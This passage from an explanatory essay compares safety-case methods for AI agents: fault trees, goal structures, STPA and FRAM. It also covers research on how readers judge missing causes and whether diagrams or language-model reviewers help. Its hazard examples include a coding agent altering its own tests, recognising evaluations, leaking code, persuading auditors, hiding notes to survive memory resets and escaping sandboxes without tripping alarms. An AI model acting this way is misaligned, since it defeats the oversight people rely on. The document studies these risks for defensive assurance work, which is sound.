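T in 40% of damaging
changes:               0.001 x (1 - 0.60 x 0.9) x 0.5  =  0.00023    (1 in 4,300)
```

The first diagram leaves out the reason to doubt the independence assumption in the second. Readers can see neither the reason nor the assumption in the result, "1 in 15,000", so it should carry the note "assumes that the agent alters tests equally often in good and bad changes".

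The last step hides the range of plausible results. Ten damaging changes in 10,000 tasks is a small sample, and the true average could plausibly be from 5 to 18. The result could therefore be between about 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 8,000, without accounting for evaluation awareness. If the board accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, the central estimate is within that limit but the top of the range exceeds it. The goal structure shows all of this as one circle that refers to a report.

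Under GSN's rules, an author cannot attach an assumption to a solution. The author can instead add the goal "the chance of a damaging change reaching production is below 1 in 10,000 per change" above the solution, attach the independence assumption to that goal, and include the range in the goal's wording. A board member would then see the assumption and the range without opening the report.

A published figure can just as easily be quoted without its conditions. In the weakest of UK AISI's simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can do), 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with below 15 percent for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 reports that the 45 percent excludes episodes in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of the total. Including them gives a rate of about 16 percent. The tested version also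 had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor could see only the model's actions. Either rate could accurately appear in an evidence node, and a board might decide differently depending on which it saw.

### Who can stop the agent, and how quickly?

A different kind of diagram can help people find failures that they have left out of all four. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, co-wrote its handbook. The analyst lists the losses that the organisation cannot accept and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws who controls what. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. For the example company:

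```
Manager
  |  deadlines, staffing            ^  progress reports
  v                                 |
Reviewers and on-call engineers
  |  approve, reject, reverse       ^  checker's reports, alarms
  v                                 |
Coding agent and production
```

For each command, the analyst asks four questions about how it could lead to a hazard. Here are possible answers for the command to reverse a change:

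| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | A script is waiting to delete records, and no alarm has sounded |
| What if the command itself does harm? | Reversing the change also removes a security fix |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | An engineer reverses the change after the records have gone |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | The engineer stops before every server has the old version |

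The analyst then works out why each of these might happen. Often nothing has broken. For instance, the alarm, the engineer and the reversal tool may all work as designed, but too slowly.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an existing sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent that it does not fully trust to run experiments on secret code, and the agent might leak the code. Mylius followed one of 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, and examined four unsafe commands in detail:

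- The safety team detects a leak but delays shutting down the agent, because the research is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- The software tells the agent to erase its memory between tasks. A bug prevents this, and nobody checks that the memory is gone.
- The software sends a suspicious piece of work to a human auditor. The agent has persuaded the auditor to trust it, and the company never rotates its auditors.
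- The agent makes small changes to files that it may legitimately edit, and uses them to leave itself notes that survive the memory reset.

Mylius says that the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and that other systematic methods might find the same problems. Nobody analysed the scenario with a different method, so the study shows that STPA can find organisational failures but not that it finds more of them than other methods would.

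STPA can also represent evaluation awareness. A controller acts on a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls, and Mylius treats the results of model evaluations as one source of that picture. If the agent recognises a test, the results are misleading feedback that gives the company a false process model of the agent.

The June 2026 study *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* went further and set aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties. The researchers objected that gradual accidents lack a clear triggering event, and that these methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts and so miss harm from interactions between working parts. They also rejected numerical risk models because there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of how inclined AI models are to cause one.

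The researchers used public documents to model a coding agent inside a generic frontier lab. Their STPA has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One result is that the safety team may order the agent's shutdown too late, because the decision procedure takes too long or the warning sits in a queue. According to public descriptions, human review in at least one monitoring system happens about 30 minutes after an agent's session ends, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time.

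This finding is useful, but the older notations can also express a late shutdown. A fault tree could include "the shutdown comes too late" as an event, and the bow-tie's detect-decide-act rule raises much the same question. STPA's advantage is that the analyst has to ask about timing for every command, including those nobody would have thought of as a safeguard.

The researchers also looked for gaps in published safety frameworks. These name someone who can allow a model to be used internally before its audit is complete, but no one with matching authority to restrict its use. The researchers note that the companies may have such a person without saying so.

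### What STPA leaves out

STPA examines the controls that an organisation intends to have, and those controls can decay without any one command being unsafe. The researchers behind *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* therefore added the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks at how normal variation in everyday work can combine to cause harm. They found four ways in which this could happen to a coding agent:

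- Exceptions to the rules accumulate, people remove alerts that never catch anything, and reviewers get more changes to read. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them weaken control at once.
- The company installs a new model overnight, but its monitors are still set up for the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the code and tests that later checks use as their standard of what is normal, so its own biases become part of the standard.
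- The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and ends up confirming the explanation rather than judging the code.

The last of these can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time, so the example company could not prevent it by moving a deadline. It could instead ask reviewers to read the code before the explanation.

FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, which is the wrong assumption for an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade its monitors. A CID suits that problem better because it shows what the agent would gain by evading them.

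Neither STPA nor FRAM produced probabilities in the study, and the researchers deliberately did not rank their findings by severity or likelihood. They warn that other analysts would probably draw different controls and find different hazards. A language model suggested many of the candidate scenarios, which may have influenced what the researchers considered. Because they worked from public documents, they could not confirm that any of the problems occur at a real company.

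### The case for several diagrams, and the cost

The notations have different gaps, which is the best reason to use more than one. The example company's CID omits any engineer who could stop the agent from altering its tests, and its bow-tie omits the reward that gives the agent an incentive to alter them. STPA adds the manager who sets the deadlines.

Mylius describes a way to connect STPA to a safety case. The top claim is supported by claims that the company prevents each loss, which are supported by claims about each hazard. Below these are the commands, how each command could be unsafe, and why it might become so. Evidence about safeguards is at the bottom. If the system changes, the safety case's author can trace which claims need revision. This structure makes it harder to forget a hazard that the analysis found, but it doesn't help find hazards that the analysis missed.

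The work may take a moderate amount of time. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months and found defects whose early correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That pilot covered only one method and aimed to keep services running, not to control AI agents. A company with five diagrams also has to keep them consistent. If it makes the test files read-only, someone must erase an arrow from the CID, re-estimate T in the fault tree and replace the report behind Sn4. If they forget one of these updates, the board may approve the agent based on a risk estimate made for the system before the change.

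More diagrams can also make a board more confident than it should be. If the same three engineers draw all five, a hazard none of them has thought of will be missing from all five. Giving one of the diagrams to someone from another team would probably help more.

A sensible start for the coding agent would be a small CID and an STPA of three commands (approve, reject and reverse). The company could then draw a fault tree only where shared misses might change the decision, and put the results and their assumptions into a goal structure. Mylius recommends that AI companies without a structured method run a pilot with one or two people, recording their hours and any new hazards they find. If the example company kept the same record for each diagram, it could drop those from which it learned nothing new.

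## How missing branches affect probability judgments

If a fault tree has an "other" branch, someone has to estimate its probability. Psychologists have studied whether people set that probability too low, in experiments on topics such as cars that won't start, the weather and job applicants. None of the experiments was about AI.

### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), gave college students a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. The named branches listed specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals or lights left on with the motor off.

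One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw pruned trees, which lacked three of the named branches. The researchers asked everyone to imagine 100 trips delayed because the car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch accounted for. They told all the groups that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

The cars were the same for every group, so "other" in a pruned tree should get whatever readers of the full tree gave to "other" and the missing branches together. The same three researchers published the average answers in a later chapter, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), *Facts vs. Fears*:

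| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
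| *What "other" should have been* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

The students who saw the first pruned tree answered almost as if the missing branches did not exist. Deleting those branches from the full tree's results and scaling up the rest to 100 percent gives 43.2 percent for the battery, 31.6 for fuel, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for "other". The second group did slightly better, assigning 22.7 percent to "other" compared with 16.7 percent from the same calculation.

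The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6.0 percent to "other". The 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5 percent, when it should have been 44.1. They moved 41 percent of the missing probability to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16 percent. Slovic and colleagues understate this difference when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The groups were small, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. The mechanics still left more than half of the missing probability out of "other", even though they dealt with the omitted causes at work.

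The "should have been" figures come from other people's estimates rather than repair records, so they show that the groups contradict each other, but not which group was closer to the truth.

A second study found the same insensitivity, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. The latter result matters more for risk assessment. In the first task, the answers had to add up to 100, so a missing branch could only change how people divided the total. A company estimating the chance of a damaging change has no fixed total, so a missing cause can make the whole risk look smaller.

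Fischhoff and colleagues also changed the tree without removing anything. Adding detail, either throughout the tree or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Splitting one branch into two had a clearer effect: people assigned the two pieces a higher total probability than the single branch. If the coding company replaced "the agent alters a test" with "the agent rewrites a test" and "the agent deletes a test", its engineers would probably attribute a larger share of the damage to changed tests.

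### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offer a possible reason why splitting has this effect. They found that people's estimates lean towards giving every listed event the same probability. They suggest that people start from equal shares, called an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting a branch in two gives it two starting shares instead of one. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

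Wording alone can change how people divide up the possibilities. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, explain this with two questions about the same event. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so the starting probability is one half. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, so the starting probability is one seventh. In an experiment published by Fox and Rottenstreich in 2003, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40 percent when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23 percent when it suggested one applicant among several.

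Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five 2003 studies with 603 Americans. The wording changed people's estimates in most cases, including the job application, but less than in the original studies. Support was inconsistent for one of the three questions in the first study and for the study in which people made a choice instead of giving a number. In the original version of that study, 23 percent chose the riskier option under one wording and 11 percent under the other. How someone divides a tree might therefore affect a board's decision less than it affects the board's estimates, although choosing between small rewards is not much like approving a coding agent.

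Could the pull towards equal shares explain the car experiment by itself? *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of an equal share and the support for the event. For a tree with n branches, a simple version is:

```
judged share = w x (1/n) + (1 - w) x (share supported by what the person knows)

w: the weight on equal shares, from 0 to 1
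```

In the full tree, mischief got 5.1 percent. Under this formula no branch can get less than w/7, so w can be at most about 0.36. Let S be the support for "other" and the three branches missing from the first pruned tree, taken together:

```
Full tree, four branches:       w x 4/7 + (1 - w) x S  =  46.8%
Pruned tree, "other" alone:     w x 1/4 + (1 - w) x S
Difference:                     w x (4/7 - 1/4)        =  11.5 points at most
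```

The pull towards equal shares could therefore lower "other" from 46.8 percent to about 35 percent, but the students gave it 14 percent, so this pull explains about a third of the shortfall at best. Even someone who knew nothing and gave all four branches of the pruned tree equal shares would have put "other" at 25 percent, higher than the mechanics or either group of students did.

### Did the students have a good reason?

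People who draw a tree of causes usually include the main ones. A missing branch is therefore some evidence that the author considered it unimportant, and a reader who trusts the author may reasonably assign little probability to "other". On this view, the researchers misled the students by breaking this convention. Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 and 53 percent of failures to the branches missing from the two pruned trees.

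Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two others in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible tree should contain, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in the probability assigned to "other".

The mechanics' answers are further evidence against the explanation that readers trusted the tree's author to leave out only rare causes. A student might rely on the author to know how often ignition systems fail, but a mechanic has little need to. Mechanics who saw the full tree blamed the ignition for 24.8 percent of failures, so it is unlikely that those who saw a tree without an ignition branch thought it had been left out because ignition failures were rare.

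The second explanation was ambiguity. Some causes fit more than one category, so a person may put a missing cause under a named branch instead of "other". For example, a driver who turns the key and hears nothing might blame the battery when the starter is broken. Russo and Kolzow studied how people sorted causes into categories, and concluded that ambiguity adds to the problem whenever the tree's author cannot remove it from the causes or the categories.

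The third was availability, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A branch labelled "ignition system" makes people think of ignition faults, but "all other problems" doesn't bring any particular fault to mind. Russo and Kolzow separately studied which causes people could come up with and found that availability was a broad threat to the accuracy of such estimates.

Trust in the author is therefore a poor explanation for the laboratory results, but outside the laboratory it can still be a good reason to give the "other" branch a low probability. This is sensible if an experienced engineer says she considered 40 causes and drew the seven that matter, although her tree is not evidence about causes she never considered.

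### Asking people for more causes

If people underestimate missing causes because they don't think of them, asking them to list more might help. Dubé-Rioux and Russo tried this with professional managers in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). The managers also assigned too little probability to "other", and having people generate more causes reduced the bias.

The remedy can backfire, however. In one of four experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Producing the longer list felt harder, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. In the later experiments, this difficulty influenced people who knew relatively little about the subject. People who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.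 Like the mechanics, they still left too little for "other", but their estimates were more accurate.

The coding company should therefore ask engineers who know the system well, and should probably have them estimate the probability of each cause they find separately before giving any figure for "other". This could make the estimates too high, because people assign some probability to every new branch just because it is listed. Six far-fetched causes might be given too high a total.

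*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that when people without special training give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, both still depend on how the possibilities are divided. Ranges also tend to be too narrow. According to Slovic and colleagues, when people set limits that should contain the true value 98 percent of the time, it falls outside them 20 to 50 percent of the time. A range of 3 to 8 percent for "other" may therefore still be far too low.

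A more promising prompt is a list of ways experts have missed causes before, and Slovic and colleagues give several. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but the average yearly loss grew because people felt safe enough to build on flood plains.

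Each of these examples suggests a question about the coding agent. Do the agent and the checker depend on the same service? Could a fault in a minor tool also disable the reversal tool? Have engineers started giving the agent riskier work because the checks seem reliable? Slovic and colleagues compiled the examples to explain overconfidence and did not test them as a remedy, but the examples at least give people something more specific to look for than "anything else".

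### An AI risk tree with a small "other" branch

These findings apply to AI only by analogy. They suggest that a low probability for the "other" branch is weak evidence that the list of causes is nearly complete, because people may assign it a low probability just because the named causes are the ones they see.

The possible size of the error is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the coding company estimates the chance of a damaging change reaching production at 1 in 20,000, and attributes 14 percent of that to "other". Suppose also that its estimates for the named causes are right. They add up to 0.000043. If "other" should have been 46.8 percent of the total, as it should have been for the first pruned car tree, then:

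```
total = 0.000043 / (1 - 0.468) = 0.000081, or about 1 in 12,400
```

With the figures from the second pruned tree, 22.7 and 61.1 percent, the total would be about 1 in 10,000, twice the original estimate and at the board's limit in the earlier example. With the mechanics' figures, it would be about 1 in 14,200. These are illustrations, and the company should not use them as correction factors, because they depend on how much the researchers chose to cut from a tree about cars. Nobody knows how much is missing from a tree about an AI agent.

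Leaving out a cause under an OR gate makes the estimated risk too low, while leaving out a condition under an AND gate makes it too high, because the analyst has missed something else that would have to go wrong. For instance, if the company forgot that a second team also reviews changes to the customer database, it would overestimate the risk of records being deleted.

The problem may be worse for AI than for cars. The mechanics did better than the students, but nobody has comparable experience with a coding agent released last month. The missing branches in the car experiment were also familiar enough for participants to think of if they tried, whereas an engineer may never think of a new way for an agent to defeat its checks. However, specialists usually spend far longer building a risk tree than a student spends on a questionnaire, and they can ask colleagues to look for gaps. No experiment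 described here measures how much that helps.

Barrett and Baum were sensible to leave the "other" branches of their superintelligence tree without probabilities, but a company that needs a total can't leave them blank. Its own history can provide some data. Suppose the company reviews 30 damaging changes and finds that nine had causes missing from its hazard log at the time. That 30% share is a much better starting point for "other" than an engineer's impression that the log looks thorough. The true share could be higher, because the company may not have noticed some of the damage, and a new model may fail in ways that the old one did not.

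The company could also run a small version of the car experiment on its own engineers. It would give half of them the full tree and the other half a copy without one branch, such as the corrupted dependency, then compare the shares the two groups give to "other". If the first group gives that branch 20 percent and the second group gives "other" hardly more than the first does, the engineers' figure for "other" is a poor measure of what the tree leaves out. With only ten engineers the result would be rough, but the exercise would take less than an hour.

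## Whether diagrams help readers and reviewers

Readers of a pruned tree underestimate what is missing from it, but people also use safety diagrams for tasks other than estimating probabilities. A board member at the coding company may want to look up who owns the rollback tool. A reviewer should notice when the claims about the two checks are not enough to support the claim above them. The board also has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to deploy. People can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so someone who quickly finds every owner may still approve a dangerous agent.

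Most experiments have tested whether people can find information, which is easy to score. Fewer have tested whether people detect flaws, and hardly any have tested whether they reach the right conclusion about safety. The studies of human readers come from computer security, software engineering, air traffic control and teaching, and none used an argument about a frontier AI system.

### Looking up facts in tables and diagrams

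In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues compared tables with diagrams that use icons for threats, vulnerabilities and the assets at risk. They asked students questions such as which assets an incident could harm. They scored the answers by recall, the share of the correct items that a student found, and precision, the share of the student's items that were correct. In one study, 69 students each used a single format. In another, 83 students used both formats, one for a healthcare scenario and the other for online banking.

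| Measure | Tables | Diagrams | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 69 students | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Recall, 83 students | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| Precision, 69 students | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Precision, 83 students | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 or more usually counts as large. The students missed 27 and 32 percent of the correct items with diagrams, compared with 11 and 12 percent with tables. They also did better with tables on questions that combined several conditions.

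Cognitive fit theory predicts the opposite, because a diagram should suit questions about how things are connected. Labunets and colleagues suggest that a table can show connections just as well when they run in a line, which would explain the result for a chain from a threat to an asset. This explanation might not apply to fault trees, which these experiments did not test, because the reader has to combine AND and OR gates.

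Most of the students were novices or beginners in security, but tables also did best with more experienced people. In *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017) gave a similar test to 61 professionals with an average of nine years' work experience. Tables again had the best recall and precision, and diagrams with text labels did better than diagrams that relied on icons. This mildly favours GSN, whose boxes contain whole sentences. Some readers probably struggle to follow a fault tree labelled only W, C* and D.

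Diagrams do not always do worse than other formats. In *Analysing the use of graphs to represent the results of Systematic Reviews* (2021), 24 people answered questions about literature reviews. The eight who used graphs scored 93.3 percent and took about nine minutes, while the eight who used tables scored 89.4 percent and took 32 minutes. The test had 13 points, so the difference in scores is about half a point and could easily be chance. The difference in time is much larger, although the participants timed themselves.

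Labunets and colleagues also survey earlier experiments on software diagrams, with mixed results. In one, people understood a system's requirements equally well from text and from a diagram, but the diagram took them considerably longer. In another, which compared written process descriptions with flow diagrams, everyone understood the text but only students who knew the notation well understood the diagrams. Diagrams helped most clearly in five experiments with 112 participants, who understood a written specification better when it came with diagrams of the system's behaviour. The coding company could likewise give its board the goal structure together with a written explanation.

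Researchers have also tested attack-defence trees, relatives of the fault tree that show how an attacker could reach a goal and how a defender could stop each step. In one example, a thief who wants the Mona Lisa enters the Louvre by the door or the window. An alarm protects the door, and the thief needs both a username and a password to disable it. *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 people online and 49 in person. Both groups scored significantly above the thresholds for good understanding. The experiments show that people can learn to read these trees, but they don't show that a tree works better than a list, because nobody in either group worked from a table or plain text.

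Participants in both experiments also liked the trees, but liking a notation is weak evidence that it works. Broccia and colleagues found almost no relationship between participants' performance and their ratings of the notation, except that those who used the trees more effectively also rated them as more useful. In two earlier experiments by Labunets and colleagues, visual and textual methods of risk assessment worked about equally well, but participants always thought the visual ones were more effective.

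Professionals who work with safety cases have mixed opinions too. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 of 19 interviewees had used a structured notation such as GSN. Many said it helped them organise information, but four were critical. One complained that arguments are about premises and reasoning, and that the notation adds unnecessary elements.

### What argument maps teach

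Finding an asset in a diagram doesn't require judging an argument. Argument maps are closer to GSN because they connect claims to the reasons for and against them. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan et al., 2018) studied 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar in drawing such maps. The students analysed extracts from philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, rose more than those of 56 students who had no training. The effect size was 0.71, so the average seminar student improved more than roughly three quarters of the comparison group.

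The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, so the seminar may have attracted people who would have improved anyway. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull's *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study* adjusted for differences between the groups in several ways and still found that the training helped. Such adjustments work only for measured differences. They also cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of 12 weeks of practice and feedback, which the comparison group did not get.

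LSAT questions are in prose, so the seminar students had learned something they could use without a diagram in front of them. A board member who looks at a finished goal structure for ten minutes gets no practice in drawing arguments. The study therefore gives the coding company more reason to have its reviewers draw the safety argument themselves than to hand them a finished diagram.

An experiment by Cullen and Sharma is more like the board's situation, because participants read an argument that someone else had already laid out. The argument was about a wall that some of the participants opposed. People who read it in prose showed strong confirmation bias. So did people who read a jumbled map, in which the claims had been moved around without regard to their logical relations. The jumbled map was meant to test whether readers of the real map were responding to its structure or just to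 a diagram that looked "smart". Its readers' bias suggests that boxes and lines don't help by themselves. If so, a professional-looking goal structure whose arrows connect the wrong claims may be no better than prose.

People who analyse arguments for themselves may want both text and graphs. In *Text vs. graphs in argument analysis* (2021), 20 people analysed political debates with a text editor and a graph editor. Each editor had advantages, and neither was better overall.

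### Two reviewers, nine pages of GSN

Nobody in these experiments was asked to find the faults in a safety case. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two of their own team do this for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). The two reviewers separately read nine pages of GSN from a European plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. They marked all the reasoning they thought faulty, then met to agree on which comments identified real fallacies.

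One claim in the argument is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Four premises support this claim, but three of them show only that someone has specified various aspects of the training, and a company can specify a bad training programme in detail. Feakins and colleagues objected to the same kind of fault in the cyber template.

Reviewer A found 15 fallacies and reviewer B found 18. Together they found 29, so only four were on both lists. Part of the gap comes from how they kept count. One faulty inference appears 15 times in the argument. B marked it every time, while A marked it four times and then ignored it. Counting that inference once gives a different picture:

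| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Counting the repeated inference once | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 |

Of the 25 fallacies that only one reviewer recorded, 11 are repeats that A had decided to stop marking. The other 14 reflect real differences in what the two reviewers noticed or objected to. Without the repeats, the two lists share only one fallacy. Each reviewer also found two cases of ambiguous or misleading language, but not the same two. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a wider variety of fallacies because A had more experience with logic.

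The two reviewers' findings overlapped so little that a third reviewer would probably have found more. The argument was a real one with no answer key, so nobody knows how many fallacies both reviewers missed, and their agreement was the only test of whether a listed item was a fallacy. Still, a company that relies on one reader should expect that reader to miss things a second would catch.

The reviewers also read a 22-page safety case in prose, which argues that a layer of clay in Switzerland can safely hold radioactive waste. B found no fallacies and A found three, one of which they later decided was sound reasoning. That leaves two fallacies in 22 pages of prose, compared with 29 in nine pages of GSN. The study can't show whether GSN encourages bad arguments or makes them easier to see, because the two cases had different authors and subjects, and the airspace case was preliminary. The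 reviewers also read only the airspace case's GSN appendix, and the main document, which was in prose, may have contained some of the missing reasons.

A fair comparison would put the same argument, with the same planted faults, into both formats. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers, but to test whether their list of 33 fallacies helped reviewers detect such errors, rather than to compare formats.

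NASA has published prose and table formats that could be compared with GSN diagrams. Heavner and Holloway designed them for people who find GSN hard to read, and describe them in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (2017). The prose version starts with the top claim and an outline of the claims beneath it, then argues upward from the evidence. It departs from the outline's order because some psychological studies suggest that readers solve problems better when a text does not follow its outline. Heavner and Holloway also advise stating each assumption only once, since repetition could make readers more confident than the evidence justifies. They do not say which format is better, and they did not test either on readers.

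Reviewers also have to notice hazards that an argument leaves out. Labunets and colleagues describe experiments by Stålhane and Sindre in which people used either written scenarios or diagrams to look for threats to a system. People found more threats involving the system's functions and its users' behaviour with the written scenarios, and more threats in its internal workings with diagrams of the messages passing between components. They apparently found more threats related to what the format showed them. If that is also true of AI, engineers with a diagram of the coding agent's software might notice that the agent can edit the settings file, but overlook the risk that a reviewer will rush before a launch.

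### Language models as reviewers

A company short of human reviewers might ask a language model to review its safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since superseded. Each model reviewed four cases, including one for a drug infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving car. With four criteria, three kinds of prompt and five runs of each combination, the study produced 960 reviews. The researchers first converted the GSN into structured text, so the models never had to read a diagram.

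There was no answer key here either. One of the researchers rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful they were, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. Detailed instructions and a worked example improved DeepSeek-R1's average from 2.92 to 1.95 and GPT-4o's from 3.59 to 2.49. Even with detailed instructions, the models were less useful at challenging the argument itself, where their average usefulness ratings were between 2.7 and 3.55, around the middle of the scale.

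The infusion pump case happened to contain some real mistakes. Two different goals were both labelled G3, and only the one about giving too little of the drug had support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the one about giving too much had no support, but Gemini wrongly reported that neither goal had any. All four models sometimes missed undeveloped goals, although GSN has a symbol for them.

The models also scored the quality of each case, and their scores agreed about as often as they would by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from -0.16 to 0.15. A company could use several models, hoping each would catch something different, but a person would still have to judge which objections were correct.

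*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tested whether automatic reviewing systems notice errors planted in a paper's reasoning. It also included edits that left the reasoning sound, to check whether a system was reacting to the flaw or to any change at all. The systems, again older than today's, failed to detect the faulty logic.

*Tampered ML* (2026) applies a similar idea to frontier models. It inserts a realistic flaw into the design of an experiment from a published machine-learning paper and tests whether a model can detect it. Because a planted flaw may turn out to be harmless, human reviewers first compare the original with the altered version without knowing which is which. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is real and serious.

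The coding company could use this design. It could replace the checker's test report in its goal structure with a report on a different version of the checker, and see whether a model or a human reviewer notices. If it also made a few harmless changes, it would learn how often the reviewer objects when nothing is wrong.

Newer research on safety cases addresses other questions. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained a program to distinguish cases written by people from cases written by GPT-4o. It scored about 0.94 out of 1. In one of their two collections, GPT-4o's cases matched 75 percent of the elements in the human versions, but scored only 0.50 for connecting those elements in the same way. GPT-4o had added the connections in a separate step, so it might have done better writing the whole case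 at once. The researchers intend the program to support expert review, and it does not judge whether a case is sound. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) deals with rating the doubts that language models raise about a case.

### Reaching the right verdict

A reviewer who finds every flaw can still reach the wrong verdict. Greenwell and colleagues found faults in all three safety cases they examined, but they studied the form of the arguments and did not try to assess whether the systems were safe. A reviewer who rejected every flawed argument might never approve anything. To test verdicts, researchers would have to count both the unsafe systems reviewers approve and the safe ones they reject.

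In *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) describe a method in which a reviewer rates each premise and each step of an argument by choosing a point in a triangle. The point combines a decision, from "acceptable" to "rejectable", with a level of confidence. Formulas then turn these ratings into a rating for the top claim. Cyra and Górski studied the verdicts but did not examine whether they were correct.

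To adjust the formulas, they gave 31 master's students short arguments with the premises already rated and asked them to rate the conclusions. They used 24 of the questionnaires, leaving out students who had cheated, skipped questions or given illogical answers. The formulas' results typically differed from a student's answer by about one level on the confidence scale and three quarters of a level on the decision scale. When students answered the same question twice, their answers differed by about as much.

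That is a good match, but Cyra and Górski had fitted the formulas to the same answers, so it would probably be worse on new ones. The students also combined ratings without any evidence to examine, and a formula that matched their answers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

Verdicts on safety are hard to test because even an unsafe system can run for years without a serious accident. At QNX, for example, nobody knows whether any of the problems that the early safety cases missed would have justified refusing certification. This difficulty helps explain why there is little evidence that safety cases work.

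Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can cheaply build a system they know to be unsafe. The coding company could train one copy of its agent to plant vulnerabilities, leave another unaltered, and have a team write the most persuasive safety case it could for each. Reviewers would then decide whether to approve each copy without knowing which was which. If half the reviewers worked from a diagram and half from prose, the company would also learn whether the format affected their decisions. It would need many reviewers and several pairs of agents to detect anything but a large difference.

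No one appears to have published an experiment like this on frontier AI safety cases, or one that tests whether their reviewers can find known flaws. The available evidence is an account of one review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argues that a model would need both great stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its surroundings) to do this, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, using Assurance 2.0 and trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

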